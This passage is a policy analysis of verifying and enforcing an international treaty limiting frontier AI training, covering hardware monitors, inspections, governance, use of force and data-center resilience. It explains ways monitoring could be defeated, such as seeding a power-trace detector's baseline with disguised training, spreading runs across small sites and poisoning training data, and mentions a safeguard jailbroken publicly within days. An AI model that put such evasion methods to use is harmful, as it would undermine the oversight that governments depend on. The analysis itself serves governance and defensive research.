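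Sensors on the power supply offer an independent check. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Earlier detectors were built from examples of forbidden training, and one caught only 43 percent of cases when the operator used an unfamiliar disguise. Kimpson's detector was built only from examples of permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches of hidden training, across five kinds of disguise. When training alternated with ordinary use, it detected all 188 episodes of training, typically within three seconds.

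The detector depends on recordings that contain only permitted work, and the operator's own chips produce them. Kimpson added 18 stretches of training, a minute and a half in all, to the 340 stretches that set the alarm level. The detector then missed every stretch of one disguised run and gave no sign that anything was wrong. It still caught nearly all undisguised training, so testing it on that would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would therefore need complete control of the chips during recording. The experiment also used a single chip, a very small model and an operator who didn't adapt to the detector.

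Features inside the chips could eventually give the most complete picture of how they are used. A chip would run only approved control software and sign a certificate stating which code, data and model it had used. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough. Intel reported 55 flaws found in 2024 in such features of its own and AMD's products, and manufacturers can't repair many hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari concludes that the tools most needed for a treaty are also the least mature, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that can meter their own use, and another four years for them to come into wide use.

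Even good sensors leave a margin of error, which matters more when the compute limit is low. If inspectors can account for the work of a 100,000-chip site only to within 5 percent, the operator could hide the output of 5,000 chips. Those chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in six days, but a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take them eight years. Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and 2,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two months. The strict ban in Scher and colleagues' draft therefore covers runs smaller than these methods are meant to detect, which is one reason the draft relies on resident inspectors.

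### Searching for undeclared sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, failed to detect a secret weapons program in Iraq in the late 1980s because its inspectors concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared. The agency has since drawn on a much wider range of information about each country. AI inspectors would need to do the same, and their chances of finding a hidden site would depend heavily on how large it has to be.

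The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of such sites with the earlier formula for training time, assuming 40 percent utilization. The last column is for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | over 100 MW | Very large data center | 7 hours | 9 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Small building with oversized cooling | 3 days | 7 years |
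| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like a hospital's | 29 days | over 70 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Shipping container | 10 months | over 700 years |

Satellites can find the sites in the top two rows if nobody disguises them. A 10-megawatt data center needs large cooling towers, which are rare on small buildings. One automated classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Electricity records are of limited help because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power day and night. A government could try to hide a site underground or inside a factory, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether inspectors could detect a data center on the seabed.

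Satellites could help enforce a limit near today's frontier, where a hidden project needs an enormous site, but they would do little to stop a determined violator of a 10²⁴ FLOP ban.

Governments can use chip records to estimate the most chips a country could be hiding. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million. If those chips were as fast as H100s and one owner had them all, that owner could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in 27 days. They probably belong to many small owners, but until somebody traces them, a government has to allow for the possibility that one owner has them all.

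People are the other main source of evidence. Google's paper on its Gemini models lists 1,254 contributors, and OpenAI's on GPT-4 lists 287, without counting builders, electricians or suppliers. If 300 people knew about a forbidden project and each had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it is 95 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because real insiders don't decide independently and a state would choose loyal people and watch them.

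Baker and colleagues propose rewards, anonymous reporting and regular private meetings between staff and inspectors to make it more likely that staff will report violations. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start almost immediately, and intelligence agencies already gather this kind of information without anyone's permission. These methods also protect technical verification, since tampering with sensors or chips requires accomplices, who might talk. They will become less effective as AI takes over more of the work and secret projects need fewer people.

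### What inspection gives away

An inspector who learns enough to clear a site may also learn how the company trains its models or where it is vulnerable to sabotage. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, adds that two features of a technology can make this problem worse, and that agreements are hardest when both are present. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to tell them apart. If the technology is deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces, close access reveals more information unrelated to the agreement.

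The same data center can train a model, serve a bank and help plan a military operation, so it is hard to tell what its AI chips are being used for, and an inspection can reveal unrelated commercial or military activity. An inspector of missile silos can count them without learning much about the rest of the economy.

Some information is less risky to disclose. Iran has already published satellite images of OpenAI's campus in Abu Dhabi, so declaring the location of a very large site gives away little. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Plans of a site's cooling, backup power and spare capacity would help an attacker much more, and a model's weights would themselves be worth stealing.

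Much of the technology described above is meant to protect that second kind of information. Hashes reveal nothing readable, and a jointly guarded facility could release only "pass" or "fail". But each side would still have to trust the equipment, because a sensor in a rival's data center could contain a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues want both sides to approve the design and take apart a random sample of the devices.

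Better technology may not end the argument over how intrusive inspections should be. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that improvements in AI help inspectors detect violations but also help them infer secrets from the same data. For example, inspectors with a better model might use a power trace that exposes hidden training to work out how a developer designs its systems. If negotiators respond by releasing less data, more doubt about compliance remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspection.

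Daley's precedent is the attempt in early 1963 to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so both sides accepted that some suspicious tremors would need on-site inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The technical difference was small. If 50 tremors a year had been ambiguous and one of them a test, three random inspections would have had a 6 percent chance of finding it and seven a 14 percent chance. Daley argues that the numbers came from political judgments about how much doubt each government could tolerate. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and they never resolved their differences. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which would have required inspections.

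Negotiators of an AI treaty could make a similar bargain by limiting the huge training runs they can check and leaving smaller ones alone. However, nuclear powers kept testing underground for decades, and developers would presumably put the same effort into whatever the treaty left out.

### What an alarm should set off

However much access they get, inspectors will raise false alarms, as the intelligence agencies did in the earlier example. Suppose that 5 percent of sites cheat, and that a test flags 90 percent of the cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest sites. Among 1,000 sites, 50 cheat and 950 don't:

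cheats flagged = 0.90 × 50 = 45

honest sites flagged = 0.05 × 950 = 47.5

chance that a flagged site is cheating = 45 ÷ (45 + 47.5) ≈ 49 percent

An alarm from this test, which sounds very accurate, raises the chance that a site is cheating from 5 percent to 49 percent, so the site is still slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. Treating the alarm as proof would punish more honest operators than cheats, and would soon give governments that had done nothing wrong a reason to leave the agreement. Ignoring such a large increase in the chance of cheating would be equally foolish.

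An alarm should lead to another check, preferably one that fails for different reasons, because repeating the same test adds much less information. If the second test is just as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, the probability that a site failing both is cheating is about 94 percent. If the site passes the second test, the probability drops to about 9 percent.

Baker and colleagues propose steps that become more burdensome as suspicion grows. Inspectors would ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, then demand closer access to the equipment, and finally ask the operator to pause some of its chips. A pause is useful while the facts remain unclear because it stops a possible violation without destroying anything. The agreement's governing body would decide the penalties for a confirmed breach.

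The number of alarms matters as well as their accuracy. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. One event is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, too many for any inspectorate to investigate. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips and respond only to persistent patterns, so short or small violations would be more likely to go undetected.

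### Training spread over many small sites

Developers can split a training run among many small sites that exchange results only occasionally. According to Ansari, startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, across continents and over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small, and spreading a run wastes some computing power, but the technique is improving quickly.

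Spreading training across many small sites defeats the methods that rely on spotting large buildings. A thousand sites with 100 chips each have the same raw computing power as one site with 100,000, and none of them would stand out in a satellite image. Chip records remain much more effective, since somebody still has to obtain 100,000 chips, and tracking works on each chip separately. Whistleblowers also remain useful because a thousand sites need more installers, landlords and technicians than one. Neither method covers the graphics cards in personal computers. If spread-out training ever becomes efficient on those, inspectors will have no practical way to monitor it.

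### Chips made before the agreement

Tracking chips at the factory doesn't cover the 20 million advanced chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues propose requiring owners to declare these chips and combining sales records, electricity data, intelligence and surprise inspections to find undeclared ones. They don't expect voluntary declarations to be enough, because each government would assume that the other was hiding some.

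Waiting for the old chips to wear out would be a mistake, because a hidden stock would shrink very slowly. In one American computing center with 1,056 advanced chips, staff replaced only about 0.45 percent a year because of hardware and memory failures. New chips would reduce the hidden stock's share of the world's computing power, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share.

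However, if inspectors track all new production, they have to search for old chips only once, and each chip they find reduces the untracked stock. That stock would be larger at the start of an agreement signed later.

### Secret research that needs little compute

Sensors and satellites would not detect a few researchers breaking a research ban with a handful of chips. Scher and colleagues propose relying on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence instead. Inspectors would also look for unapproved methods in permitted training runs, but a careful team would not use its method in any run they could see. With so few people involved, it is also unlikely that anyone would report the project.

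Automated research, which supporters of MAIM most want to stop, would need too many chips to hide easily, but its AI systems would be running an existing model rather than training a new one. Kimpson's detector treats that as permitted work. The network tap would record little, because the systems could keep their results inside the data center. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps between the machines, and Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors test samples of what models produce. Either method would bring inspectors close to a developer's most valuable secrets.

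## Who would run an agreement, how it would answer breaches and when its limits would end

In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors report anything suspicious to a Coalition Technical Body, which also tracks chips, reviews training runs and maintains the rules on restricted research. An Executive Council, whose only founding members are the United States and China, oversees the technical body. The council acts only when both countries agree, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director can change a training threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

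### A council of two, the United Nations or a club

The case for such a small council is that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that two governments can decide faster than twenty. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if only these two countries stopped, developers elsewhere would catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every country to join eventually, and expect American and Chinese influence to bring in the reluctant ones. So far the two governments have agreed only to an official dialogue on AI, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

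A United Nations body would have more legitimacy with other countries. It could also turn to the Security Council, which can lawfully authorize force against a state that breaks the rules. But Russia, Britain and France have vetoes there as well, so a dispute over Ukraine could hold up a penalty for an AI violation. The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, offers a way around part of this problem because no single country can veto a decision of its 35-member board. In 2006 the board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council.

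A club of American allies could start sooner. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, and several of them already coordinate their export controls. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty they could begin with, which would require audits of models, security and company governance above a compute threshold. But a club without China would either hold back only its own members or be used to hold back China, which would then have little reason to join.

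Under a two-country council, states with few chips would take on the same duties as the founders but have no vote, and amendments would take effect as soon as the United States and China agreed on them. To attract these states, MIRI proposes offering supervised use of the members' data centers, technical help and partial funding for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips, and members would ban imports of their AI services.

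These states matter for more than their chips, because researchers could move to one that had not joined. MIRI warns that even a few researchers could greatly strengthen a project there. Taiwan is a harder case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities without having joined the nuclear treaty.

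Deadlock is the most likely way for a council of two to fail. The first signs would be administrative, such as a director's post that stays empty, a late budget, or emergency thresholds that lapse because one member won't confirm them. In a larger body, a more likely failure is that small members stop bothering to comply. The signs would be missing chip declarations or advertisements for foreign AI researchers.

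### From a question to a penalty

Scher and colleagues set out a series of responses to a suspected breach:

| Step | Who decides | Grounds | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Any party | A concern | Answer within 5 days |
| Challenge inspection | United States and China together | Credible information | Access within 24 hours of approval |
| Pause of a training run | Technical body, subject to veto | Worrying abilities or behavior | None set |
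| Loss of chips, call for sanctions | United States and China together | A finding that a party broke the rules | None set |
| Sabotage or military attack | Any party alone | Credible evidence | Review afterwards |

During the 24 hours before a challenge inspection, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspected country and the country that asked for the inspection must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

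The voting rule undermines all this in the cases that matter most. An inspection needs the approval of both council members, so the United States and China could each block any inspection of its own sites, as well as any finding that it had broken the rules. Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. Even though that rule makes inspections harder to block, no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

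Inspections might also be too slow. If inspectors could enter only after a five-day query and a one-day wait, a site with 100,000 H100 chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP before they arrived, twenty times the proposed ban's threshold. An order to pause the run would therefore have to come before the inspection, while the facts were still in doubt.

Denying a violator new chips would work slowly. It would stop a country that was still building up its computing power, but one that already had a large stock of chips could use them for years. Trade sanctions could hurt such a country sooner if its main trading partners joined in, but neither penalty would stop a training run that was due to finish within a week.

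Governments could easily let small breaches pass to avoid a confrontation, and then have no practice in responding when a large breach occurs. Early signs of this would include late answers to queries, long disputes over who the inspectors will be, and governments that share their suspicions privately but never file a query.

### What force the draft allows

The public dispute over using force to stop AI development dates from March 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in *Time* that governments should halt large training runs worldwide and be willing to bomb a rogue data center if necessary. Critics took this as a call for violence. Yudkowsky replied that he meant governments enforcing an international agreement, and that he opposed violence by individuals.

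Article XII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues permits "Protective Actions", which include hacking to sabotage AI development, seizing chips, and military attacks that disable or destroy hardware. Any party may take them against any country or group, including one that never signed, if there is credible evidence that the target is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. Outside emergencies, the party must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

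The attacker would not have to prove what the target intended. Under Article II, the parties must assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. In 2025, a training run just large enough to be banned cost little more than a million dollars. An attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out bombing a university over one such run. But the attacker would make that judgment itself, and the council would review the attack only afterwards. Since the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could veto any criticism of its own attack.

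Together, these articles make it easier to get permission to attack a site than to inspect it. If China suspected an American data center, it would need American consent to send inspectors but could claim authority under Article XII to attack without anyone's consent. Drafters could fix this by letting inspections proceed unless most members objected and by requiring several members to approve an attack. They would also have to define credible evidence. Even a very accurate test flags many innocent sites, so a single alarm might justify an inspection but not an attack.

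Even as drafted, authorized disruption is subject to conditions that unilateral sabotage is not. The limits are public, so a developer knows what could provoke an attack. The attacker must explain publicly what it hit and what would make it stop, though it can delay the statement for security reasons. It may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government, and it must stop once the coalition confirms that the dangerous work has ended. The other parties promise not to retaliate. Under both systems, however, one government can decide alone to attack.

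A government that wanted to attack for other reasons could misuse this freedom. Signs of misuse would be frequent claims of an emergency, public statements that never appear, and targets that do little AI work.

### Whether an attack would be lawful

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, specialists in the law of cyber operations, list three exceptions in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. The affected state may consent, the Security Council may authorize force, or a state may defend itself against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent.

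Scher and colleagues rely on self-defense and argue that the speed and scale of the danger may justify acting early. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were considering ordinary military competition, and a government convinced that a run would kill everyone could make a stronger case. That government would still have trouble showing that a run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP was an imminent attack, because developers passed that level years ago without disaster.

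Consent is a better legal basis for using force against countries that sign. By accepting Article XII, a government arguably agrees in advance to an attack on its own illegal data centers. Members of the African Union have similarly given the union a right to intervene in their countries in cases such as genocide. But a government facing an attack would surely say that it no longer consented, and the UN Charter overrides other treaties where they conflict. Countries that never signed have not consented, so lawful force against them would need a real case of self-defense or a vote of the Security Council, where the United States and China could each use a veto to protect a friendly country.

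Hacking has a better chance of being legal. Corn and Jensen believe that most cyber sabotage, including poisoning training data, causes too little harm to count as force. It could still be unlawful intervention if it coerced another state in that state's own affairs, and they say this depends on the details of each case.

A right to use force does not make every target lawful. Just Security's analysis of Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers separates whether Iran could lawfully use force from the rules on how a state fights once a conflict has begun. Under those rules, attackers may strike only military objectives and must avoid excessive harm to civilians. A data center that trains a forbidden model may also run hospital software, so even a strike approved by the Security Council could be illegal.

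Powerful states sometimes use force even when the Charter forbids it. According to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, the American strikes on Iran in 2026 had neither Security Council approval nor a valid claim of self-defense. Legality still affects how other governments respond, since they are more likely to join sanctions against a violator than to support an attack they consider a crime.

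### Enforcing limits on a nuclear power

No treaty can make it safe to bomb a nuclear-armed country. The military precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are attacks on Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025, neither of which had nuclear weapons. They also cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), tested a bomb in 2006 and faced sanctions instead of airstrikes. A government willing to break the ban on training would hardly feel bound by its promise not to retaliate. The threat in Article XII is therefore least believable against the two countries that founded the agreement and most believable against those that pose the smallest danger.

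A country could respond less dangerously by resuming its own AI program. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this threat for two countries that have paused. With Gan's invented payoffs, each country gets 2.5 points if both keep the pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other finds out too late. If p is the chance that the other side finds out in time, cheating doesn't pay when

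p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This requires p to be at least 32 percent. At that minimum, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so monitoring that is good enough to deter a government that weighs the risks might not stop a reckless one.

The threat is believable in this example because the betrayed country gets 1 point if it restarts and 0.6 if it stands by. But a government that thought a race would probably kill everyone would do better not to restart. MIRI holds roughly that view of a race to superintelligence, so for MIRI this penalty would bring back the danger the agreement was meant to remove.

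A third option, proposed in Plan A, a 2026 plan from the research group AI Futures Project, is to build the penalty into the chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chips would eventually contain software that lets either the United States or China halt them. The threat to halt chips is much easier to believe because it can be carried out without a missile strike and reversed later. However, each government would have to trust the other not to switch off its data centers during an unrelated dispute.

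A cheater would also try to disable the switch first. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that other countries might then have to destroy the chips, and that a delay of days could be fatal, since the cheater could use the time to fly in troops to defend its data centers. Forethought suggests placing data centers in other countries and keeping the owner's forces well away from them. This would make enforcement against a nuclear power more credible, because an attack would not hit its home territory. But its leaders would have to accept that foreigners could seize or destroy some of their most valuable property.

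### When to relax the limits

Governments will want to know what would end the limits before they accept them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for guidance in nine earlier agreements. Four concern nuclear weapons or defenses against them: the START treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the NPT and the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The others are the Biological Weapons Convention, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Paris climate agreement, and the Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. None defines a success that would end it. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied country can leave.

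Finke proposes four properties for a condition that would relax an AI limit. It should be accurate, meaning that it tracks the real danger even when companies have a financial interest in appearing to meet it. Governments should be able to verify whether developers have met it. It should leave each country enough sovereignty to change course, and it should preferably have a precedent. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and rates the main options as follows:

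| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for relaxing the limits, but nobody knows how to define it well. Finke describes a safeguard that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed this within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first test would have relaxed its limits too soon. An absence of accidents is easier to measure, but people who oppose relaxing the limits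 could cause accidents deliberately, and a good record with today's models is weak evidence about much stronger ones.

Finke recommends that governments start with a compute limit and decide later when to raise it. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The proposal is modeled on the ozone treaties but reverses their order. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries mainly to research on the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke puts the limits first because AI develops too fast for governments to study it before restricting it.

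What happens if governments disagree matters as much as the condition for ending the limits. Under Finke's plan, the limits expire unless governments agree to continue them, so a country that wants to resume training only has to refuse every proposal. Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date, and raising its limits permanently requires both council members to consent, so either can keep the limits in place by refusing. A government that mainly fears losing control of AI should prefer the draft without an end date, while one that fears falling permanently behind would find Finke's five-year limits easier to accept.

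Five years may also be longer than an agreement can last. In Gan's example, one country starts six months behind the other and would need 12 months to overtake it with a secret project. After a two-year pause in which both keep adding chips, the same project would take only 5.7 months. Inspectors would then have less time to catch it, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating would become more expensive. After 18.9 months, monitoring would cost more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this limit to 31.8 months, little more than half of Finke's five years. These dates depend on invented payoffs, but the mechanism is plausible, and it gives negotiators a reason to limit chip production as well as training.

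Limiting production would also make the end of the agreement safer. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which would multiply it about a thousandfold in five years. If the limits expired all at once after that, developers could attempt a far larger jump than any they had made before. Raising the compute limit in steps, as Finke proposes, would let them test each new level before going higher.

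A fixed term usually fails because companies and governments spend it preparing for the restart. Signs of this would be growing stocks of idle chips, research plans dated just after the deadline, and a new organization that still had no staff in its second year. An agreement without an end date can fail by outlasting its purpose. If safety researchers in several countries said the danger had passed and the council refused to discuss it, governments would start looking for ways to leave.

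### Leaving with a stock of chips

Most arms control treaties let a country withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Finke would require only four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips for a frontier run, members could leave before it overtook them. If no outsider could do this, Finke would not allow withdrawal.

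Under Scher and colleagues' draft, withdrawal would take 12 months, mainly to protect the countries that stay. During that year the departing country would have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking machines. After that, other countries could still attack it under Article XII if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond those they readily found in earlier treaties. In the 2025 version published as *Article XV* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, an international agency would have supervised the handover. Scher and colleagues' draft gives council members a direct role, so if the United States left, it would have to let Chinese officials help supervise the removal of millions of American chips.

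A country that believed its survival was at stake would probably keep its chips. With a site like Colossus 2, it could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in about 18 days. The remaining members could impose sanctions or restart their own programs, but they would have little time to do either. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of their draft, including shared off-switches, chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licenses, and data centers on foreign soil. These safeguards would all have to be in place before any country wanted to leave.

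Very strict exit rules can also make an agreement less stable. Finke points out that a government that sees no lawful way out is more likely to cheat, and an open departure at least gives the others some warning. A country might move chips out of shared sites, post soldiers at its data centers or turn inspectors away before it announces its departure. North Korea ordered the IAEA's inspectors to leave in December 2002, two weeks before it announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

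## Reducing the danger before an agreement exists

MIRI expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, and so far the United States and China have only agreed to talk and to warn each other of accidents. In the meantime, each government can act alone to make attacks on its own AI developers less rewarding.

### Making an attack pointless

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to fight back. In the 1950s, American bombers were based at a few airfields where a surprise attack could have destroyed them, which gave both sides an incentive to strike first in a crisis. Submarines and hardened silos weakened that incentive because enough missiles would have survived an attack to retaliate.

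Frelinger and Mueller draw on this history in their AGI Rideout strategy, which RAND published in April 2026. They want the American AI industry, and whatever it depends on, to be able to keep working after an attack. They also want the United States to develop ways to counter the military capabilities that AI might give a rival, so that a rival with a lead would gain less from aggression. The strategy aims to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and to leave future leaders as many options as possible. It is not meant to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

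The earlier decision rule gives a rough idea of how much resilience would be enough. In its invented figures, a missile strike had a 50 percent chance of success and an expected loss to the attacker of 210 points, and the delay was worth 800 points if the rival would otherwise win. If backup sites cut the value of the delay to 400 points, the strike would gain at most 0.5 × 400 = 200 points, which is less than the expected loss even for an attacker certain that the rival was about to become dominant. Hidden sabotage is harder to discourage this way because the attacker expects to lose so little. With a 30 percent chance of success and an expected loss of 12 points, sabotage could still be worthwhile until the value of the delay fell from 200 points to 40.

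Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers to stay vulnerable, because under MAIM a project that rivals can't damage is one they can't deter. The disagreement comes from different assumptions:

| | Rideout | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | A war that starts from fear of falling behind | A rival's superintelligence, or loss of control of it |
| If a rival gets there first | Other states can still defend themselves | Other states may never recover |
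| Effect of sabotage | Raises the risk of war | Stops a project without war |
| Who restrains a reckless project | Its own government, if anyone | Rival governments |

Rideout is weakest on the second row. If a superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear forces within months, that country would gain little from its data centers having survived. Resilience also does nothing about loss of control, and it removes one of the few ways outsiders might stop a project that was going wrong. MAIM depends on the third row, where the evidence is poor. Most known forms of sabotage would delay a well-prepared developer by days or weeks, and a strike that caused a longer delay could start a war.

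A government that doesn't know which assumptions are right could reasonably begin with resilience, because Iran has already attacked data centers, while training runs don't yet seem close to giving anyone a lasting monopoly of power. That judgment could change quickly if a developer let AI take over its research. A frightened rival might also see a backup site as a threat, and persuading it otherwise is harder than building the site.

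### Keeping out thieves and saboteurs

Some protection makes sense under either strategy. Even supporters of MAIM want developers to keep terrorists and criminals away from their models, and these supporters gain nothing if a disgruntled employee can ruin a training run.

Insiders with authorized access could steal a company's designs, damage its equipment, tamper with its software or enable a later cyberattack, according to American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). In a survey it cites, 61 percent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to American data centers, up from 40 percent in 2024 and ahead of ransomware. The survey measures worry rather than attacks, but the ByteDance case shows that the worry is reasonable.

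The easiest defense is to reduce the number of people who can change a run on their own. Suppose one employee in a thousand would sabotage a run if a foreign government asked. If 1,000 employees can change the training code, the chance that at least one of them is disloyal is 63 percent. With 50 employees, it is about 5 percent. If two of the 50 must approve every change, a saboteur needs an accomplice, and the chance that the group contains at least two disloyal people is about 0.1 percent. This last figure is too low, because spies recruit accomplices and a busy colleague may approve a change without reading it.

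RAND's 2024 study of model weights by Nevo and colleagues recommended similar measures against theft, including storing the weights in fewer places and giving fewer people access to them. Governments can do what companies can't, such as checking whether a job applicant has links to a foreign intelligence service. They would have to vet applicants carefully, because many leading researchers at American companies come from China, and treating them all as suspects could drive them to work for a rival.

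### Backup copies and spare chips

To recover from hidden damage, a developer needs off-site copies of older checkpoints as well as the latest one. A checkpoint takes up about 16 bytes per parameter, including the extra numbers used in training, so one checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would fill 16 terabytes. Keeping one for each day of a 145-day run would take about 2.3 petabytes, which costs very little compared with the run itself. The developer should store the copies where nobody can overwrite them, or an intruder could damage them along with the model.

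A developer could also look for tampering while the run continues. A separate team might repeat one randomly chosen hour of training each day on other machines and compare the results, which would add about 4 percent to the run's compute. If this exposed the damage after five days instead of 30, the delay in the earlier illustration would fall from 40 days to 15. But the check would miss poisoned data, because the second team would train on the same data.

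Backups also create more targets for thieves. If each storage site has a 1 percent chance of a break-in each year, the chance of a break-in at one or more of three sites is almost 3 percent. Developers can encrypt the copies and split the key among several people, so that a thief who reaches one site can't read the copy there. Those people must then be able to meet quickly after an attack to unlock a backup, and they should practice doing so.

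Spare chips, which can shorten the delay after a strike to about a week, are much more expensive. At $30,000 each, a second set of 100,000 H100s would cost $3 billion, not including the data center. Few companies would leave such a set idle, but a developer can use a second site to serve customers and switch it to training in an emergency, or pay another company for the right to take over its chips.

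The second site also has to be far enough away that one attack can't disable both. Most of the continental United States gets its electricity from three largely separate grids, so a developer could put the two sites on different ones. This would make an attack less tempting, because the attacker would have to succeed twice and a strike on two American sites would look even more like the start of a war.

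### Where to build

Keeping frontier training in the United States avoids some of the danger, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that projects there move faster than in most other countries. But permitting rules, political opposition and a shortage of grid capacity are making it harder to build there, while the largest American technology companies plan to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026.

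Some of that construction is going to the Persian Gulf. Microsoft has committed $15.2 billion to AI infrastructure in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI has announced a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia, according to Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*. By the earlier power estimate, 500 megawatts could run about 360,000 H100s, enough to finish the illustrative 145-day run in 40 days. Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March 2026, eight months after President Trump signed an order that called data centers critical to national security and told agencies to speed up their permits.

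Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival. A site abroad is especially exposed, as Iran's threat against OpenAI's campus in Abu Dhabi showed. The host government also gains influence over the site because it controls the electricity and can decide who enters the country to work there. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes a possible future in which the United States depends on the Gulf for computing power, the Gulf states depend on American technology to diversify their economies, and each side can put pressure on the other.

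The Arab Gulf States Institute wants Gulf governments to treat AI campuses, chip clusters, undersea cable landings and the power systems that supply them as a single class of critical infrastructure, with security standards, incident reporting and emergency plans like those for ports and airports. The institute also wants Gulf states to be able to rely on each other's infrastructure after an attack. That would help if one site failed, but the Iranian attacks of March 2026 damaged data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on the same day. A backup for a frontier training run in the Gulf should therefore be on another continent.

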